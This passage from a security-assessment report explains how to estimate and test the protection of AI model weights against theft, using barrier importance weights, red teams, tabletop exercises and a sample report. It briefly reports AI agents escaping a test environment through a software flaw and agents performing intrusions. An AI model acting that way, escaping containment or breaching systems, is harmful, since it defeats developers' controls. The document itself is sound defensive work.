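Changing the probabilities tests only part of the model. The stray-copy control's weight stays between 0.93 and 1 in all 64 runs, but adding encryption with separate keys cuts it to 0.099. The assessor should therefore repeat the test with and without each disputed route, barrier or shared account.

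For larger models, assessors need to sample combinations at random instead of computing every one. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each sample from one expert, which keeps a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates together. Assessors should likewise take all the values in each sample from one team, because drawing each barrier's probability from a randomly chosen team would mix optimistic and pessimistic estimates and make the results look more stable than they are.

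### The cost of a shared model

Using two teams costs more than using one, and it can be slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts to find nine who would take part, and they say a process like theirs takes weeks or months. With a second team, more people also know the routes into the developer's systems. Where that is too expensive or too risky, a second assessor could independently list the routes and check only the barriers with the highest control weights. In the invented model, the second assessor would catch a missing stray-copy route while skipping most of the argument about personnel vetting.

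The reference model also fits a particular developer less closely, and that fit was what made path-based weighting attractive. Teams that can't change the model will agree on a diagram that doesn't match the developer's system, but teams that can change it freely will again produce different diagrams. A workable compromise is to let each team add or remove routes if it cites evidence from the developer for every change, and to report agreement separately for the common routes and the additions.

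Two teams can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose the reference model omits stray copies and both teams accept it without looking further. Their rankings match, with the outbound limit first, and both calculate a 1% chance of theft when the true figure is 5.9%. Two teams that ask the same language model to suggest routes could make the same kind of error, because both would miss the routes it leaves out.

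## Testing the control weights and reporting the score

Comparing two teams' results won't reveal a route that both overlooked. The most direct check is a red team, a group of people who try to break in as a real attacker would, with the developer's permission.

### Where the red team starts

A red team that always starts outside the network will rarely test the last barriers. In the invented model before encryption, only about one exercise in ten would reach the outbound limit. The team should also start further along the routes, for example with a staff login, or with a readable copy of the model weights that it still has to get out.

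RAND's SL4 calls for a test of the second kind, with both automated and manual attempts to exfiltrate data from inside the protected environment. A dummy file as large as the model weights would be enough for this test and wouldn't put the real weights at risk.

An assessor can also roughly check the control weights by varying the team's starting point. To test a barrier's Birnbaum importance, the assessor can give the team a way past the barrier in one exercise and put the barrier out of bounds in another. If the team completes a theft as soon as it learns where a stray copy is, but makes no progress with an insider's help, the results fit the weights of 0.990 and 0.011.

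No developer can run enough exercises to measure small probabilities. Ten full attempts would all fail 54% of the time if the chance of theft were 5.9%, and still 20% of the time if it were 15%. Single barriers are easier to test, but showing with 95% confidence that the outbound limit fails at most 10% of the time would take 29 independent attempts to get past it, all unsuccessful. Attempts by one team are seldom independent, because a team that finds a flaw can usually exploit it again.

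A few attempts can still correct a bad estimate. Suppose the assessor originally put the chance of beating the limit at 10%, and gives that estimate the same weight as one success in ten earlier attempts. If the red team then beats the limit in two of five attempts, the combined record is three successes in fifteen, or 20%. This doubles the importance of the weight interface, from 0.047 to 0.094, although nobody has tested the interface.

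For each attempt, the team should record where it started, which barrier stopped it, how long it took, whether anyone noticed, and any steps missing from the diagram. The missing steps deserve the most attention. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran in a test environment with no direct internet access. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages. A diagram that showed the lack of direct internet access as a complete barrier would have omitted that route.

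International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes another unlikely starting point from the same month. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI began with a vulnerability connected to Discourse, third-party forum software, then got into an employee's ChatGPT account and eventually reached OpenAI's internal code repositories. OpenAI fixed the flaws and paid the researchers $6,500. Private code is not the same as model weights, but few people mapping routes to a protected store would think to start at a discussion forum.

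### Talking through attacks

Some attacks, such as bribing an engineer, are too harmful or expensive to carry out as a test. Others target a system the developer hasn't built yet. The US Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes an exercise for military systems in which people talk through attacks instead. An operational team of people who use, defend and maintain the system plans an ordinary mission. An opposing team, usually of four to eight people, plans attacks to stop the mission, and a control team runs the exercise.

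| Step | Usual length | What the teams do | Version for model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 30 to 60 days | Choose people, scope, missions and rating scales; collect system documents | Make theft the attackers' mission; withhold the existing route diagram |
| Execution | 3 to 5 days | Present and discuss attacks one at a time | Ask staff which barrier would stop each step |
| Analysis | 30 to 60 days | Turn the notes into a table of rated attacks | Add missing routes and revise failure probabilities |
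| Reporting | Varies | Write a technical brief and an executive brief | Write a confidential annex and a public summary |

During execution, an attacker proposes an attack in general terms, often as a "what if" question. The operational team explains what staff would notice and which defences would apply, and the attackers change their plan in response. Notetakers write down the attacks, the replies and the assumptions, because the ratings depend on all three.

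The analysis takes three meetings of up to three days each. At the first, participants check the description of every attack and assign the open questions. At the second, they agree on ratings for likelihood and impact on the mission, normally on a scale of 1 to 5. At the third, they settle the overall risk and decide whether to test the attack, accept or hold the risk, mitigate it, or study it further.

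Each attack has its own row in the table. Steps that only give access or let the attacker move through the network go on a separate sheet from those that affect the mission. The control team later chains the steps into complete stories for the report. This suits route drawing because one stolen login may serve several routes, and the assessor needs to describe it only once.

An assessor of model-weight security would have to change the impact and likelihood ratings. Every completed theft has much the same impact, so an impact scale would barely distinguish one route from another. The Department of War lets analysts include the difficulty of gaining access in the likelihood rating of a later attack. If they do, multiplying the likelihood ratings along a route would count the access step twice, as with RAND's feasibility scores.

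The exercise can find routes that specialists have missed. In early exercises, participants identified portable USB drives as a threat nobody had considered. But the attacks only have to be plausible, and the Department of War does not expect the list of them to be exhaustive. The department regards testing as the most effective way to settle doubts about the findings. An attack that participants have only discussed is therefore better evidence that a route belongs on the diagram than of how often the attack would succeed.

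### How well models have predicted break-ins

In *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012) tested 18 ways of combining CVSS severity scores into a rating for a whole system. They checked how each rating correlated with the time attackers needed to compromise the system, using 34 successful live attacks on ordinary computer networks during an international exercise with more than 100 participants.

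The severity scores alone did not accurately reflect the time needed. Ratings that used more of the data did better, and those based only on the most severe flaw were less promising. This is a reason not to rely only on the number of barriers on the shortest route, which also measures the weakest point. The parallel is loose because the study rated flaws in systems, not barriers on routes. Its data also contained only successes, so it can't show which systems would have held out.

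Sommestad and Sandström (2015) tested route predictions more directly in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*. They ran the network analyser MulVAL on 199 virtual machines belonging to eight fictitious organisations. Two teams of Swedish government security specialists then attacked the networks for 48 hours with publicly available tools and gained full control of 40 machines.

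| MulVAL's prediction of full control | Compromised | Not compromised | Share compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |

The attackers were more than three times as likely to take a machine that MulVAL had rated as safe than one it had not. All 34 compromised machines that it had rated as safe had a flaw that the vulnerability scanner missed, and one missed Windows flaw was behind 24 of the compromises. Adding the missed flaws by hand corrected only seven of the 34 predictions, because MulVAL also treated remote attacks as giving only limited privileges. With both errors corrected, it predicted all 40 compromises.

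The other mistakes are harder to judge. A machine that wasn't compromised in two days might have been compromised in a week, so some of the 74 predictions of success counted as wrong may have been right. The networks were also much more out of date than a typical company's. Even so, the result is bad news for anyone who trusts the output of a graph built from scans. Sommestad and Sandström saw little reason to doubt the program's logic, and traced the missed compromises to its data and how it interpreted that data.

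Neither study tested control weights. An assessor could adapt the second design by writing down, before the red team starts, which barriers they expect to stop it and how often, then comparing these predictions with the results.

### Too few thefts to learn from

Assessors of model-weight security have almost no incidents to check their estimates against, while insurers can check theirs against thousands of fires. As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading developer's model weights appears to have been publicly confirmed.

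Even if five leading developers had each gone three years without a theft, that would not show that the barriers are strong. If each developer had an 18% chance of a theft each year, a record that clean would still occur about one time in twenty. The calculation assumes that developers notice every theft and make it public, which seems unlikely when the thief is a state.

Outside opinion of the defences is not reassuring either. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that security assessments placed both companies at or below RAND's third security level (SL3). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said that neither fully meets SL3.

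The definition of theft also affects which cases can be used to test the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six China-based firms ran large campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. These cases provide no evidence about the barriers around a protected store, so they would help only an assessor who counted imitation as theft.

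Failed intrusions could provide better data if developers recorded how far each one got, but developers would currently struggle to compare their records. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found no common vocabulary for events such as the exfiltration of model weights. It recommends a shared classification of AI incidents.

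### Estimates that go out of date

RAND published its feasibility scores in 2024, before AI agents could carry out intrusions. Its later work shows that part of the situation has changed quickly. In an earlier study, people had up to eight hours to attempt hacking challenges using AI chatbots from August 2025. Both novices and more technical users almost never solved the harder challenges.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, with simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour and all of them for less than $20 in total, well within the time and budget of an OC1 attacker.

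For a step that involves breaking into an unpatched, unmonitored machine, an assessor could reasonably give OC1 attackers at least the score RAND gave OC2. This is a rule of thumb, not a result of the study. The targets were passive, and Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They also note that AI may help defenders. For a closely monitored barrier, it makes more sense to raise the upper end of the range than to move the whole estimate. The results give no reason to change the estimate for bribery.

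Attackers with more skill gain too. Willison, a software developer, quotes results from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to turn reported flaws into working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 120. At Mythos Preview's 17% success rate, an attacker with ten independent flaws to try would succeed at least once about 85% of the time. Newer models have since appeared, so these figures are better treated as a minimum.

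Such changes alter the control weights as well as the total. Suppose agents double the failure probabilities of the stray-copy control, credential protection, supplier vetting and the weight interface, but don't affect personnel vetting or an outbound limit built into hardware. The chance of theft in the invented model rises from 5.9% to 12.8%. The outbound limit's importance triples, from 0.094 to 0.282, because attackers reach it more often. Personnel vetting becomes slightly less important because attackers have easier ways in.

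An assessor should recalculate after any of these events:

- The developer adds a copy of the model weights, removes a barrier or puts two barriers under one account.
- A red team finds a missing route, or beats a barrier much more often than expected.
- A benchmark or an incident shows that attackers can now do something the estimates treated as difficult.
- The assessment passes an expiry date, perhaps six months after the evidence was current.

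Benchmarks can give earlier warning than incidents. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models were capable of such an attack. The assessor can set a trigger in advance, such as a model solving half of ExploitGym.

### Gaming and secrecy

A developer that knows the control weights can make only the repairs that raise its score. Suppose the invented developer has a second stray copy, missing from the diagram, on a customer's premises, and an attacker has a 5% chance of taking it. If the developer encrypts the copies on the list, its reported chance of theft falls from 5.9% to 1.5%, while the true chance falls from 10.6% to 6.4%. The repair was worth making, but the score now understates the chance of theft by a factor of about four.

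One answer is for the assessor to keep some test routes secret. The assessor publishes the rule, such as "every place that holds model weights counts", but not all the places the red team will try this year. If the developer does well on the published routes and badly on the others, the score is probably measuring preparation for the test. Developers could fairly object to secret routes that bring in requirements they haven't seen, but not to ones that only apply a published rule to another server.

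A published route diagram would also help attackers, who could skip much of their reconnaissance and go straight to the weakest barrier. The Department of War suggests holding an exercise at the Secret level even when the system documents are unclassified, because the potential vulnerabilities may be more sensitive. It also encourages teams to share attack scenarios after removing anything that identifies the system. Assessors could build a common list of model-theft routes in the same way.

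When the assessment covers a single developer, the diagram, the failure probabilities and the red team's notes belong in a confidential annex. The public summary can give the method, the date, the security level examined and the general kinds of gap. Even this may reveal too much, since announcing that one route has a single barrier encourages people to look for that route. The assessor could delay publishing that finding until the developer has fixed the gap or a set deadline has passed.

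When a score's inputs are secret, outsiders can't check it, and a developer may call a finding sensitive when it is merely embarrassing. A second assessor with access to the confidential annex can confirm that the summary matches it. This is weaker than public scrutiny, but probably the best check available until the security gaps are fixed.

### A report on the invented developer

Suppose an assessor finds three gaps at the invented developer. Stray copies are unencrypted. The outbound limit misses one connection in ten. One administrator account controls both the weight interface and the limit, and an attacker inside the network has a 5% chance of taking it over. The account creates three more routes, one for each way into the network. The main page of the confidential report might look like this:

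| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Fewest barriers on any route | One, on the stray-copy route. SL3 requires two independent layers, so the developer does not meet it |
| Attacker and goal | One OC3 operation seeking a usable copy of the model weights |
| Routes considered | Seven: the stray copy (one barrier), three through the shared account (two barriers each), and three through the interface and the limit (three barriers each) |
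| Chance of theft | 7% to 19% for one operation |
| Main assumptions | The attacker tries each route once. Apart from the shared account, barriers fail independently |
| Not examined | Copies on customers' premises, staff of the cloud provider, theft of disks, distillation |
| Valid until | Six months from the date of the evidence, or the first trigger for recalculation |

The range comes from varying the two estimates that the assessor trusts least. At the lower end, the stray-copy control fails 2.5% of the time and the attacker uses a random connection. At the upper end, the control fails 10% of the time and the attacker has an 80% chance of finding a connection that the limit misses. The report should state that the real uncertainty is wider, because the other estimates stay fixed.

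A second table lists the gaps in order of priority:

| Gap | Why it matters | Chance of theft after this repair alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted stray copies | Nothing else protects a copy that an attacker finds | 5% to 11% |
| Connections that the limit misses | An attacker who finds one avoids the last barrier | 6% to 13% |
| Shared administrator account | One takeover defeats two barriers | 4% to 17% |

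Encryption comes first because it reduces the upper end of the range most and adds a second barrier to the route that has only one. Splitting the account's powers reduces the lower end slightly more than the other repairs do. With all three repairs, the chance of theft would be between 1% and 2%.

The developer can use this report to decide what to repair first and where to send the red team next. Its board can consider whether to keep a more capable model in the same system before the repairs are complete. A regulator or customer can see that a claim to meet SL3 would be false, and why. The report is a poor basis for ranking this developer against another if their score ranges overlap. It also can't be used to forecast thefts per year, since nobody knows how many operations the developer will face.

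The barrier count comes first in the report because a high total can hide a route with too few barriers. Under route counting, the stray-copy control accounts for 10% of the total. A developer with every other barrier in place but no stray-copy control would score 90 out of 100, yet anyone who found a stray copy could steal the model weights. An assessor should not publish a total while any route has fewer independent barriers than the level requires.
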